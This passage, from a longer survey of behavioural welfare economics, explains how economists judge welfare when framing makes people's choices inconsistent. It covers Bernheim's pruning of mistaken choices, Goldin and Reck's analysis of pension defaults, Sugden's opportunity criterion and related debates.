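The analyst therefore first decides which choices deserve deference and then applies P* to them. A choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood the options or their consequences, given the information available, and chooses differently when they understand. Norma's choice of the yellow box, which holds pears, is a mistake only if she would take the red box, which holds apples, after looking inside both. If she prefers pears to apples, she made the right choice for the wrong reason. This definition avoids a circularity that Bernheim finds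 elsewhere, in which economists identify mistakes by comparing choices with true preferences, and identify true preferences from choices that aren't mistakes.

By this standard, most answers to Tversky and Kahneman's paired gambles are mistakes, because respondents evidently overlooked how their two choices combined, and people who saw the totals chose differently. In the disease problem, we exclude the choices of anyone who wrongly took "200 people will be saved" to mean that more might live. If someone understands full descriptions of both programmes and still switches between frames, we cannot identify a mistake, so both choices stay in the domain and the programmes remain unranked.

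Bernheim's worked case involves compound interest. One investment puts in $10 and grows by 6% a day for 15 days, and another pays $24 after 15 days. The payoffs differ by only a few cents, since 10 × 1.06¹⁵ is about 23.97. But someone who adds 60 cents a day will expect the first to pay only $19. Suppose this person would pay up to $20 for the plain promise and only $16 for the equivalent investment. The gap alone doesn't prove an error, because the two descriptions might draw attention to different things. If the person also fails a test on compound interest, the analyst can drop the $16 valuation and keep the $20 one. By that valuation, refusing the compound investment at $18 costs this person $2.

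Bernheim and two colleagues used this method to evaluate a course in financial education. The course taught people a good deal about compound interest and, on average, corrected their tendency to undervalue investments that earn it. But it didn't make them better off overall. The motivational parts changed their behaviour and the explanations didn't, so people raised their valuations whether or not those valuations had been too low.

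Pruning also makes it possible to judge a frame. Suppose a worker who knows little about finance saves nothing if left alone, and 10% of income after seeing advertisements with happy pensioners on cruise ships. Neither choice reflects an understanding of saving. After sessions with a neutral adviser, the worker understands the options, chooses 8%, and prefers 10% to nothing if those are the only choices. Bernheim concludes that counselling everyone would be best, but that the advertisements are an improvement if counselling costs too much. This ranking rests on the worker's informed choices, so the government doesn't have to decide how much people ought to save.

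Bernheim thinks some well-known work falls short of this demanding standard of evidence. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that shoppers buy less when price labels include sales tax than when it is added at the till. They treated the choices made with tax on the label as correct. Bernheim objects that their own survey found shoppers knew about the tax. The label may have reminded shoppers of a tax they would otherwise have forgotten at the shelf, or it may have made them think about handing money to the government, which they are entitled to dislike. Only the first explanation would show that purchases made without tax on the label were mistakes.

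Chetty and colleagues could skip this question because they assumed that each shopper has one stable preference, so one of two conflicting choices must be wrong. Goldin and Reck make the same assumption, but Bernheim doubts that it has a legitimate basis. Without it, analysts need separate evidence of confusion for each choice they discard, and P* leaves the options unranked when there is no such evidence.

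## Recovering the preference behind the frames

P* leaves the sure programme and the gamble unranked, but economists who assume that each person has one stable preference can recover it if they know how a frame distorts choices, much as a navigator who knows a compass's error can correct the heading.

### Working back from a theory of mistakes

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, start with rankings that one person has displayed on different occasions. They add a theory of the distortion, a function D that gives, for each possible true ranking ≻, the set D(≻) of rankings the person might display. A true ranking ≻ is compatible with the data if D(≻) contains every displayed ranking. If no ranking is compatible, the data refute the theory. If several are, the analyst can rely only on what they have in common. Standard economics assumes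 that D(≻) contains only ≻, so a single reversal refutes that assumption.

Suppose a canteen lists its fruit alphabetically. On Mondays a diner takes the cherry if there is one and otherwise the apple. On Fridays the same diner takes the apple if there is one and otherwise the cherry. On both days the diner takes the banana only when neither of the others is available. P* doesn't rank the apple and the cherry, because the diner sometimes chooses each over the other.

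One theory of how the diner chooses goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who called the behaviour satisficing. The diner reads down the list and takes the first fruit that is good enough. If none is, the diner goes back and takes the best one. The standard for good enough may vary from day to day.

On Monday the diner passed over the apple to reach the cherry, so the apple wasn't good enough. The diner must like the cherry more than the apple, whether or not the cherry was good enough. With no cherry on offer, the diner took the apple even though it wasn't good enough, so the banana wasn't good enough either, and the diner likes the apple more than the banana. The only ranking consistent with these choices is cherry, apple, banana. On Fridays the diner has lower standards and both the apple and the cherry are good enough, so the diner takes the apple, which comes first on the list.

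The diner's choices could have refuted the theory. Monday's choices do refute a variant in which the diner can't go back and ends up with the last fruit on the list if nothing is good enough. Under that variant, someone who finds neither the apple nor the banana good enough would end up with the banana when only those two are on offer, but the diner took the apple.

Other theories suit other kinds of data, such as rankings. Suppose a voter ranks three parties Left, Centre, Right in one survey and Centre, Right, Left in another. If voters make at most one error per survey, and each error swaps two neighbouring parties in their true ranking, this voter's true ranking must be Centre, Left, Right.

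An analyst with a theory of mistakes can even contradict P*. Suppose a manager ranks four job candidates (Cat, Ben, Ann, Dan) on one occasion and (Dan, Ben, Ann, Cat) on another. Both rankings put Ben above Ann, so P* does too. But suppose the analyst believes that anyone who reverses two candidates also reverses each of them with everyone who truly ranks between them. Then the first ranking can't be the true one, because the manager later moved Ann above Cat without also moving her above Ben, who ranks between them. Only two true rankings fit the analyst's belief, (Cat, Ann, Ben, Dan) and (Dan, Ann, Ben, Cat), and both put Ann above Ben. In each case, the manager swapped the middle pair on one occasion and reversed the whole list on the other.

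Few people would hire Ann over Ben on this basis. The conclusion is only as good as the theory of mistakes, and the two rankings don't support that theory over another. Rubinstein and Salant defend such theories by arguing that welfare judgements need some assumption about how preferences lead to behaviour. More data can remove comparisons from P*, whereas under a fixed theory they can only narrow the list of compatible rankings.

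### When even a full model isn't enough

Benkert and Netzer (2015), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, consider an analyst looking for a good nudge, a change of frame that improves people's choices without restricting them. They assume the analyst knows exactly how each frame distorts each possible preference, and can choose the frames and observe what the person does. Even then, the analyst sometimes can't find a good nudge.

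Suppose the diner's true ranking is cherry, apple, banana, date, and either of the top two is always good enough. The diner then takes whichever of the two comes first on the list. Trying more lists can't show which one the diner prefers, but the canteen has to know this to pick the best order. On Mondays and Fridays the analyst could find out because the diner's standards changed, and the apple fell short of them on Monday. With fixed standards, the analyst doesn't have that evidence. Someone who always keeps the default is an even harder case, since the analyst can learn only what the default was from their choices.

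A different weakness is much easier to deal with. Suppose an online grocer shows two fruits on its first page and two on its second, and a shopper with the same true ranking turns to the second page only if everything on the first is out of stock. With the apple and the banana on the first page, the shopper seems to rank the fruits apple, banana, cherry, date. The frame distorts only comparisons between pages, so the shopper really does prefer the apple to the banana and the cherry to the date, which leaves six of the 24 possible rankings.

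The grocer then puts the apple and the date on the first page, and learns that the shopper prefers the apple to the date and the cherry to the banana. Four rankings remain, and in all of them the apple and the cherry are the two best fruits. The grocer can put those two on the first page and be sure that the shopper will make no mistakes, although it doesn't yet know which one the shopper prefers.

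Benkert and Netzer prove that enough data will identify the best frame exactly when enough data would identify the true preference. They also describe a large class of models in which the analyst can't rule out even one frame as worse than another. Write d(≻, f) for the ranking that a person with true ranking ≻ displays under frame f. The models in this class satisfy

d(d(≻, f), g) = d(≻, g)

for all frames f and g. A new frame therefore wipes out every trace of the old one. Someone whose true ranking was d(≻, f) would behave exactly like someone whose true ranking was ≻, and for that person f would be the one frame that did no harm. Satisficing with fixed standards belongs to this class, and so does always keeping the default.

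Even when the preference can be identified, identifying it may take many observations. For some models with m options, the analyst needs m! − 1 observations, which is 23 for four options and 719 for six. The grocer, however, never needs more than three arrangements of its pages, no matter how many fruits it sells.

### Counting the people the frame doesn't move

Most data sets show each person under only one frame, so neither P* nor a model of individual mistakes has much to work with. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, study whole groups instead, and use weaker assumptions about how frames work. They consider two options and two frames and make four assumptions:

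1. The frame doesn't affect which option a person prefers (frame separability).
2. The frame a person faces has nothing to do with how that person would choose, as when a company assigns frames at random (frame exogeneity).
3. Anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option (the consistency principle).
4. If the frame moves people, it moves them all in the same direction (frame monotonicity).

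In their example, an internet company wants to use its customers' data for advertising. When customers have to opt in, 40% let the company use their data. When they have to opt out, 65% do. The 40% who share under opt-in are acting against the default, so by the fourth assumption they would also share if sharing were the default. Likewise, the 35% who refuse under opt-out would also refuse under opt-in. The remaining 25% follow the default.

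| Customers | Under opt-in | Under opt-out | Share of all customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always share | Share | Share | 40% |
| Never share | Refuse | Refuse | 35% |
| Follow the default | Refuse | Share | 25% |

So 75% are consistent choosers, and by the third assumption their choices reveal what they prefer. Of these, 40 ÷ 75, or about 53%, prefer to share. The company can work this out without knowing which customers are consistent.

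The calculation doesn't show what the 25% who follow the default prefer. The proportion of all customers who prefer to share their data is therefore between 40%, if everyone in that group would rather keep it private, and 65%, if everyone in it would rather share. Someone who thinks that people swayed by a default have no real preference could leave them out and use the 53% figure for the other customers.

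Goldin and Reck apply the same idea to referendums. Suppose 55% support a measure under one wording and 75% under another, and the measure needs two-thirds to pass. If officials give each wording to half the voters, support averages 65% and the measure fails. But 55% support it under both wordings and 25% oppose it under both, so 69% of the consistent voters support it. Mixing the wordings pulls the result towards 50%, because the voters who follow the wording split evenly.

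The fourth assumption matters a great deal, because contrarians, who share only when sharing isn't the default, look just like consistent customers. Half of them are counted among those who share under opt-in and half among those who refuse under opt-out. If some customers are contrarians, anywhere from 53% to 100% of consistent customers could prefer to share, and anywhere from 5% to 100% of the population. Most people could even prefer to share when most refuse under each frame. Suppose 30% share under opt-in and 40% under opt-out. If the 30% are all contrarians and the 40% all follow the default, the remaining 30% never share, and as many as 70% of customers might prefer to.

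### Who wants the pension

Goldin and Reck apply the method to a large American health care and insurance firm, using data that Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea had studied. In April 1998 the firm began to enrol new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Enrolment was 49.1% among employees who had to opt in and 85.9% among those who had to opt out. By the same arithmetic as before, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol. The share of all employees who preferred to enrol lies between 49.1% and 85.9%.

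If employees took the default as the firm's advice, as McKenzie and colleagues found people do, the default might change what they thought best for them, and the first assumption would fail. Goldin and Reck reply that if employees saw the default as advice, we would expect those whom the firm hadn't enrolled automatically to move their contributions to the new default rate of 3% of salary, but they didn't. In support of the fourth assumption, every group of employees they looked at enrolled more under opt-out. This is weaker evidence, because a group's enrolment can rise even if it contains a few contrarians.

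To narrow the range, an analyst has to infer or assume what the employees who follow the default prefer. Goldin and Reck divided the staff by pay, age, sex and race, and found that groups with a larger share of consistent employees also had a larger share who preferred to enrol. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent employees, the higher-paid group was also about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment. The people most sensitive to the default therefore seem to be the least likely to want the pension.

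| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to enrol | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| They want the same as consistent employees | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| They are no keener than consistent employees | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
| They want the same as consistent employees with the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| They follow the default because little is at stake for them | 56.1% | 69.2% |

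The fourth row relies on matching. Low-paid employees are more likely to follow the default, so the analyst gives more weight to what consistent low-paid employees want. This works if, among people alike on all four characteristics, those who follow the default want the same things as those who don't.

The last row drops that condition. In this case, people opt out of a default only if the benefit outweighs the effort, so those who keep it are close to indifferent. In a group that mostly favours the pension, people close to indifference are more evenly split than the rest, so the estimate falls to 56.1%. Under both methods, the estimated share of employees who prefer to enrol is still about 70% or more, although the methods rest on very different explanations of the default's effect.

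An experiment could test these assumptions about people who follow the default. Suppose the internet company simplifies its privacy form, and 45% of customers then share under opt-in and 50% under opt-out. The share of consistent customers rises from 75% to 95%, and the share who consistently agree to the use of their data rises from 40% to 45%. Only a quarter of the 20% whom the simpler form made consistent therefore want to share. Although 53% of the original consistent customers preferred sharing, at most half of all customers do. Goldin and Reck call a change like the simpler form a decision quality instrument. It has to affect how easily the default sways people without affecting what they want, and the pension data contained no such change.

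### When the planner doesn't know which frame to trust

When a person's choices conflict, a planner can't learn what that person prefers from estimates of what most people prefer. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, assume that each person's choices under any one frame follow a single ranking, and that one of these rankings is the person's true preference. The planner doesn't know which one. If one option ranks above another under every frame, it must be truly better, as under P*. Otherwise, the planner has to weigh the frames against each other.

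Suppose the planner can say how likely each frame is to be the true one. Write ψ(f) for the probability that frame f is, and u(x, f) for the value of option x according to the person's choices under f. Under Naik and Reck's first criterion, option x is worth

w(x) = Σ ψ(f) u(x, f), adding over every frame f

A planner who can't settle on one set of probabilities may value each option under whichever plausible-seeming set is worst for it, then pick the option with the highest value. If every set is plausible, this means judging each option by the frame under which it looks worst.

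Both criteria require values that the planner can compare across frames, and the planner can't get these from choices alone. In the earlier illustration of prospect theory, the sure programme and the gamble were worth 14.1 and 8.2 under the lives-saved wording, and −40 and −32.7 under the deaths wording. If the two wordings have equal probabilities, the gamble has the higher average. But those figures counted losses double. If losses count the same as gains, the values under the deaths wording become −20 and −16.3, and the sure programme has the higher average. The person makes the same choices in the disease problem either way, so the planner can't use them to work out which average is right.

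The more cautious criterion also has a problem here. The planner would always defer to the deaths wording, simply because the theory counts deaths as losses and so assigns every outcome a lower value under that wording.

Naik and Reck don't claim to have solved this problem, which they compare to the difficulty of weighing one person's welfare against another's. They suggest measuring value in money from a starting point where the frames agree. Defaults offer such a point. Many models explain why people keep a default by assuming that opting out is a burden, for example because it takes effort. The burden may be real, or a bias may make opting out seem harder than it is. Someone who keeps the default avoids the burden, so both views value the result equally. Goldin and Reck study how to set a default without knowing which view is right in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*.

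Suppose two workers would ideally save 4% and 8% of their pay. Each loses the square of the gap between what they save and their ideal, and each behaves as if opting out cost 20.

| Default | What the workers do | Total loss if the cost is real | Total loss if the cost is a bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Both keep it | 8 | 8 |
| 30% | Both opt out and save their ideal amount | 40 | 0 |

An absurdly high default is a good way to make people choose for themselves, provided that opting out doesn't really hurt them. If the planner thinks there is less than a one-in-five chance that it does, the 30% default has a lower expected loss than the 6% default. But if opting out does hurt people, the 30% default is worse by 32. The 6% default gives the same result either way, so a cautious planner picks it.

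Naik and Reck find a similar pattern for one person. A default set at the amount the person would choose if opting out were free is robust, but an extreme default isn't. Similarly, a cautious government that taxes a product because buyers overlook its harm to themselves should move the tax from its best guess towards the rate that suits the worst case.

They also offer a way to judge the welfare of people who give extra weight to the present. On Monday, such a person counts Monday in full and Tuesday at a discount, and on Tuesday does the opposite. A planner who gives each day's view the same weight counts both days equally. The planner therefore adopts the patient, long-run view even if impatience isn't a mistake. This requires the extra weight to be equally strong every day, which may not be true of someone who was impulsive at 20 and is careful at 60.

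### Shared mistakes

Goldin and Reck's third assumption fails if people make the same mistake under both frames. Suppose a worker can have $80 today or $100 next year, and gives next year's money only 70% of its full weight. The $100 then feels like $70, so the worker takes the $80 whichever payment is the default. Because the bias is the same under both defaults, the analyst would record a preference for $80, although the worker may think it a bad choice from a distance. Goldin and Reck accept this limitation. If the analyst could also see the worker choose between payments in one year and in two, the bias would show up as another framing effect.

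Among the firm's youngest and lowest-paid employees, most of the consistent ones preferred not to enrol, which present bias might explain. Goldin and Reck offer another explanation. Employees could keep the employer's contributions only if they stayed two years, so those who expected to leave sooner had less reason to enrol. Across groups, the share who stayed two years closely tracked the share who preferred to enrol (R² above 90%). That suggests the employees had good reasons for not enrolling, but it doesn't rule out bias, since impatient people may also change jobs more often.

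Inattention can cause a similar problem. According to Naik and Reck, Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay showed in *Revealed Attention* (2012) that a shopper may notice only one of two products whenever both are available, and so always buy it despite liking the other more. P* would then rank the product the shopper buys above the one they prefer.

Their own method uses evidence of what the shopper noticed. They assume that removing a product the shopper hadn't noticed doesn't change which other products the shopper notices. Suppose a shopper buys the Ace laptop when Ace, Bolt and Core are on sale, but buys Core once Bolt sells out. Bolt's absence changed the choice, so the shopper must have noticed Bolt when it was on sale, and buying Ace revealed a preference for Ace over Bolt.

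Goldin and Reck use a related model to defend their third assumption in the case of defaults. In the model, passive people consider only the default and active people consider both options. Anyone who chooses the same option under both defaults has chosen against the default in one of the two cases, and so must have considered both options.

### Rival models

Bernheim's point that several models can fit the same choices is a more serious difficulty, because those models may imply opposite preferences. Benkert and Netzer give an example that carries over to the disease problem. In one model, people choose according to their true preference under the lives-saved wording and against it under the deaths wording. In the other, they choose according to it under the deaths wording and against it under the lives-saved wording. If someone's choices reverse in the usual way, the first model implies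 that they prefer the sure programme and the second that they prefer the gamble. Both models explain both choices, and since the two wordings are the only frames, no further choices between the programmes could show which model is right.

Benkert and Netzer show that uncertainty about the model is sometimes harmless. If choices can identify a person's preference under one model, they still do when the analyst also allows that the person may be fully rational. But when the models disagree about which frame distorts choices, analysts need evidence beyond the choices themselves. The eye-tracking data that Bernheim would accept could show that a shopper never looked at the second page, but it is much harder to imagine a recording that would show whether talk of deaths distorts people's judgement or sharpens it.

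Netzer said in a University of Zurich statement that nobody can conclusively judge whether nudging makes sense until economics, psychology and neuroscience offer a consistent way to assess it. This may be too pessimistic where researchers can measure mistakes directly, but even then, a nudge that changes behaviour as intended may not improve welfare. Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *When do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, tested labels on sugary drinks and on cars that use a lot of fuel. The labels reduced purchases of both but may have made buyers worse off, because they made the distortions in people's choices more uneven.

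A better model of mistakes can help only if there is a true preference to recover. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that economists have no good reason to assume there is one.

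## Welfare without a hidden true preference

Infante and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, call the method they criticise preference purification. When someone's choices conflict, an economist using this method treats at least one of them as a mistake, works out what the person would have chosen without the mistake, and uses that to measure their welfare.

Often nothing outside the person shows which choice was the mistake. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had already received the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Everyone went home with either a mug or money, so owning the mug first seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much. But we can't tell whether $7.12 was too high or $3.12 too low.

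Household energy is an easier case. Competing suppliers sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest one. We can safely call this a mistake, because we can rank the tariffs by the final bills, whatever the customer thinks of them. We have no comparable way to rank a mug against money.

### The perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

The best-known argument for purification concerns a cafeteria. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler observe that customers tend to take whatever food stands out on the counter, and that the cafeteria's director has to make something stand out. She can't give customers what they would choose on their own, because that depends on her display. Sunstein and Thaler want her to choose the display that makes customers better off "as judged by themselves", by which they mean according to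 what customers would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

This helps the director only if these ideal choices don't also depend on the display. Sunstein and Thaler's point that real people fall short of the ideal doesn't imply that ideal people would ignore the display.

Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who wants the cream cake when the cake is at the front and the fruit when the fruit is at the front. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and knows every published fact, but otherwise feels exactly as Joe does.

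SuperReasoner knows how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. To rank them, he also has to know how much enjoyment he would give up for his health, and Joe's feelings may not determine that. Suppose the cake offers 10 units of enjoyment, and the fruit offers 6 of enjoyment and 3 of health. If Joe's concerns imply only that a unit of health is worth between 1 and 2 units of enjoyment, the fruit is worth between 9 and 12, compared with 10 for the cake. More thinking won't narrow that range if there is no further fact to discover.

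SuperReasoner still feels drawn to whichever food is at the front. If he takes it, he hasn't overlooked any information, made a logical error or given in to a temptation against his better judgement. Infante and colleagues conclude that he breaks no principle of sound reasoning, so removing Joe's errors need not stop the frame from affecting his choices.

The argument assumes that Joe's concerns don't settle his choice, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, finds such cases highly plausible because everyday decisions involve so many vague and dissimilar desires. But if one option is better on every count, SuperReasoner will pick it wherever it is placed.

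Infante and colleagues can accept the objection that a perfect reasoner can't prefer a cake only when it is at the front, because its position doesn't make it any better. SuperReasoner then has no preference between the cake and the fruit, only an inclination, and he still breaks no rule by following it.

Another objection is that a rational person must close the gap. Thoma allows that this may be right, since someone who settles on one option arbitrarily and sticks to it avoids money pumps, which are series of trades that lose money. Infante and colleagues doubt that money pumps can show this, because someone who refuses every exchange also avoids them, even though no ranking explains what that person ends up with. Closing the gap wouldn't help the director anyway. If SuperReasoner tosses a coin and then always eats fruit, she learns nothing about Joe, who hasn't tossed a coin.

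Leonard Savage described resolving an inconsistency of this kind in his own preferences. He preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences violate his own theory, so he imagined a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. In both problems, the two options differ only for tickets 1 to 11, where the safer option always pays $500,000 and the riskier one pays $2,500,000 on ten tickets and nothing on the other. Savage decided he would rather have the $500,000 on those tickets, reversed his second choice and said he had corrected an error.

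Infante and colleagues think Savage found a third frame in which his feelings were clearer and used it to decide. This is a sensible way to make up one's mind, but it doesn't show that he had that preference all along, or that other ways of reflecting would have led him to it.

Some economists use a formula to remove supposed errors from people's choices. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's conflicting answers to a survey about risky treatments. They fit prospect theory to the answers, remove the decision weights and the extra weight on losses, and use expected utility theory to choose the treatment. Infante and colleagues question what error this corrects. People who answer such a survey can read the probabilities in the questions and would repeat them correctly if asked, so they have no false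 beliefs about them.

The doctor still has to choose a treatment. Infante and colleagues accept the formula as a way to make untidy data fit a model, just as an economist modelling unemployment may have to give every worker one home address, though some have two and some have none. But they reject the claim that the formula's result is what the patient really wanted.

### Valuing opportunities instead

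Robert Sugden's alternative is to evaluate the options people have, regardless of which they choose. Under his individual opportunity criterion, a person is better placed with option set B than with option set A if B contains everything in A and at least one more option. The criterion doesn't require the person's choices to be consistent.

Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, compares this to choosing a pension at 30. You don't know whether you will want a world cruise, nursing care or a large bequest to stray dogs when you are 80, but you can see that a larger pension would let you do more. A financial adviser can recommend it without having an opinion on how you should spend it. Sugden offers his advice to citizens who are deciding what they want from markets and governments, whereas most welfare economists advise a planner who decides on people's behalf.

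In the cafeteria, every display offers the same opportunities as long as the same foods are on sale at the same prices. The criterion therefore gives the director no reason to prefer one display to another. It does give her a reason to add soup to the menu, and to keep the cake even if customers would be healthier without it. Joe knows that he will sometimes want cake and sometimes fruit, so he may well want both on the counter. A cake at the back of the counter is still available and a cake in a locked cupboard is not, so anyone applying the criterion has to decide how hard a cake can be to find or reach before it stops counting as available.

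A market needs another version of the criterion, because one person's purchases can raise prices and so shrink other people's options. Sugden's strong interactive criterion requires that any arrangement a group could reach by trading among themselves either is already open to them at market prices or leaves someone with less than they could have got in the market. Suppose Ann has ten apples, Ben has ten loaves, and apples and loaves trade one for one. If Ann gave Ben three apples for two loaves, she would end up with seven apples and two loaves, but she could have had seven apples and three loaves at market prices. Sugden shows that every competitive equilibrium meets this criterion, whether or not people's choices are consistent.

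The individual criterion ranks few changes. If the director replaces the cake with soup, neither menu contains the other, so the criterion leaves them unranked. Bernheim also objected that an economy either meets the market criterion or fails it, with no degrees in between. Sugden accepts this and sketches an extension in which a change is an improvement if it expands the set of arrangements open to each group. Removing a trade barrier between two competitive economies then counts as an improvement, although the resulting price changes shrink some people's options.

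A more serious objection is that people may want protection from their own shifting preferences. Sugden discusses residents of a small town who wish they could stay away from a new hypermarket but can't resist its prices. The hypermarket adds to their options, so by the individual criterion they are better placed, even if they would vote to keep it out. Sugden concedes that his book said little about such cases and was perhaps too casual in doubting that they are common. Residents could be allowed to bind themselves, for example with a card that blocks their purchases at the hypermarket. But this adds an option today and removes one tomorrow, so someone has to decide whether the opportunities of today's resident or tomorrow's matter more.

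Sugden does accept protecting people against errors they acknowledge. Most consumers would admit that they don't read all the small print in an insurance contract, so they could reasonably want a regulator to make insurers display the important clauses. Sunstein supports rules that force car makers to meet fuel-economy targets, arguing that buyers neglect fuel costs even when the label shows them. Sugden replies that this argument can justify the rules to buyers only if they agree that they neglect fuel costs.

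Sellers also choose frames, and they do so to increase sales. The trader who relabels the beef only adds offers that the shopper may refuse, so each offer is an improvement under the individual criterion, even though the shopper ends up 10 cents poorer. Sugden's reply in earlier work was that a responsible person treats their past, present and future actions as their own, including those they wouldn't choose now. This is plausible for Joe and his cake, but much less so for a shopper whose trader has studied which label works on which day.

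### What an economist can still claim

Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, replies that his own approach doesn't need a hidden preference. If the choices that survive his pruning conflict, the analyst reports a range for the person's welfare. His reasons for deferring to people don't require them to be consistent either. Two of these reasons, that a person's life is their own and that nobody else has direct access to their experience, apply to Joe as much as to SuperReasoner. Sugden has since called it unfair of him to describe the approach as "rather unhelpful".

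Sugden and Bernheim still disagree about pruning. Sugden accepts Bernheim's verdict on Norma's yellow box, but not his treatment of compound interest. When an investment is described by its growth rate, Bernheim discards the valuations of people who fail a test. Sugden answers that a final payout and a rate of return are two ways of summarising the same investment, like two languages, and investment firms advertise with both. People who haven't studied finance may not value an investment by working out the payout and then discounting it, so failing the test doesn't show that they have a wrong payout in mind.

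Bernheim suggests a test that could favor one description over the other. People who see only the growth rate may pay to learn the payout, while people who see the payout may pay nothing to learn the growth rate. If so, they treat the payout as the information they need. This is a good answer for investments, but not for the disease problem, where anyone can subtract 200 from 600 and nobody would pay for the other wording.

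Thoma wants to keep what she calls the anti-paternalist ideal, that economists should judge effects on people by those people's own view of their interests. She argues that a hidden preference can't serve this purpose. If it is an actual state of mind, everyone whose choices conflict is acting against their own better judgement, which is hard to believe of people who give the Allais answers. If it is only what the person would want under ideal conditions, it may have little to do with the actual person. For example, someone who knew everything might not want to read, but that is no reason to take away an ignorant person's books.

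She solves this by basing welfare on what people want from their options, such as taste, health and a low price. As in Bernheim's later account, people rank the snacks only when they have to choose, but they usually have these desires already. A choice can then be a mistake by the person's own standards even if the person has no hidden ranking.

This gives a different reason to trust P*. If Joe's menu also had a stale bun with 4 units of enjoyment and none of health, it would be worse than the cake and the fruit however he weighs health. If he never takes the bun when either is available, his choices reflect that. His choices between the cake and the fruit change with the display because his desires don't determine which he prefers. Thoma therefore thinks an economist can say that the bun is worse for Joe, should say nothing about whether the cake or the fruit is better for him, and should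 call a choice a mistake only on strong evidence.

Sugden replies that the desires may also change with the frame. Having fruit in front of him may make Joe care more about his health. If so, the range from 1 to 2 isn't fixed. But P* can still apply, because it ranks the bun last only if Joe passes it over in every frame, whatever he cares about at the time.

Thoma admits that her approach still lets economists overrule people about the means to their ends. She wonders why someone who defers to people's mistaken views about what is good for them shouldn't also defer to their mistaken views about how to get it.

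### Which principle to give up

Each of these positions gives up something that standard welfare economics took for granted. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, identify three principles:

- **Normative individualism:** x is better than y for a person only if they choose x over y in at least one frame, and it is certainly better if they do so in every frame.
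- **Context-independence:** what is better for a person doesn't change with the frame.
- **Consumer sovereignty:** in each frame, what a person chooses is what is better for them in that frame.

If choices never vary with the frame, individualism implies context-independence and sovereignty. Suppose x were better for someone in one frame and y in another. By individualism, the person would have to choose x over y in some frame and y over x in another, which is impossible if their choices never vary. Context-independence therefore holds. Sovereignty also holds, because whatever a person chooses in every frame is better for them.

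Context-independence and sovereignty contradict each other when choices vary with context. Joe takes the cake or the fruit, whichever is at the front. Sovereignty implies that the better food changes with the display, which context-independence rules out. Individualism allows either answer, so the theorist has to choose between the two principles.

| Approach | Context-independence | Consumer sovereignty | What the theorist relies on |
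|---|---|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel | Kept where choices agree | Kept where choices agree | Evidence that the person misunderstood |
| Sunstein and Thaler | Kept | Dropped | A picture of the error-free chooser |
| Harrison and Ross, who infer attitudes to risk from simple laboratory tasks | Kept | Dropped | The assumption that such tasks reveal what people want elsewhere |
| Sugden | Dropped | Kept | The value of having more options |
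| Kahneman, who adds up how good or bad each moment feels | Dropped | Dropped | A rule for adding up moments |

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev suspect that Sunstein and Thaler, and Kahneman, also violate individualism in practice, because their conclusions depend so heavily on the theorist's own idea of welfare. Goldin and Reck's method, like Sunstein and Thaler's, keeps the assumption of one stable preference and gives up sovereignty for people whose choices depend on the frame.

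Lecouteux and Mitrouchev also suggest treating a person's choices in different frames like the votes of different people. Arrow proved that no voting rule for three or more options can meet four conditions at once. Applied to frames, the conditions are that the rule always produces a complete and consistent ranking, ranks x above y whenever the person does so in every frame, ranks each pair using only choices between those two, and doesn't let a single frame decide everything. P* gives up completeness, while Sunstein and Thaler let the error-free frame decide. Naik and Reck's averages depend on how strongly the person favours an option in each frame, which choices alone don't reveal.

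Lecouteux and Mitrouchev prefer to keep individualism and weaken sovereignty. Under their principle of consumer autonomy, we can defer to a choice only if the person knows about every irrelevant feature that influenced it. If a supermarket used scent to change shoppers' moods and they didn't notice, their choices would fail this test. This partly answers the objection about sellers. The director could put up a sign explaining that customers tend to take what is at the front. If Joe reads it and still takes the front item, his choice stands as long as he doesn't mind being swayed, but not if he minds and can't help it.

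Lecouteux and Mitrouchev acknowledge that the theorist still has to judge which features are irrelevant. In their example, a politician uses a team of supporters to inflate his visibility on social media. A theorist may think this matters to a voter because it shows that the politician is untrustworthy, while the voter may consider it an acceptable way to campaign.

Kolmar (2026), in *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics*, argues that such judgements are unavoidable. He identifies five points at which behaviour leaves welfare undetermined. They include how to divide up the options, what rule the person uses to choose, and how satisfying a preference relates to the person's experience. Another is that people face options they have never experienced. Any version of the theory definite enough to rank options has to fill these gaps with claims about what people ought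 to care about. Kolmar concludes that economists who say they are only following people's preferences are applying an objective standard of what is good for those people, without defending it.

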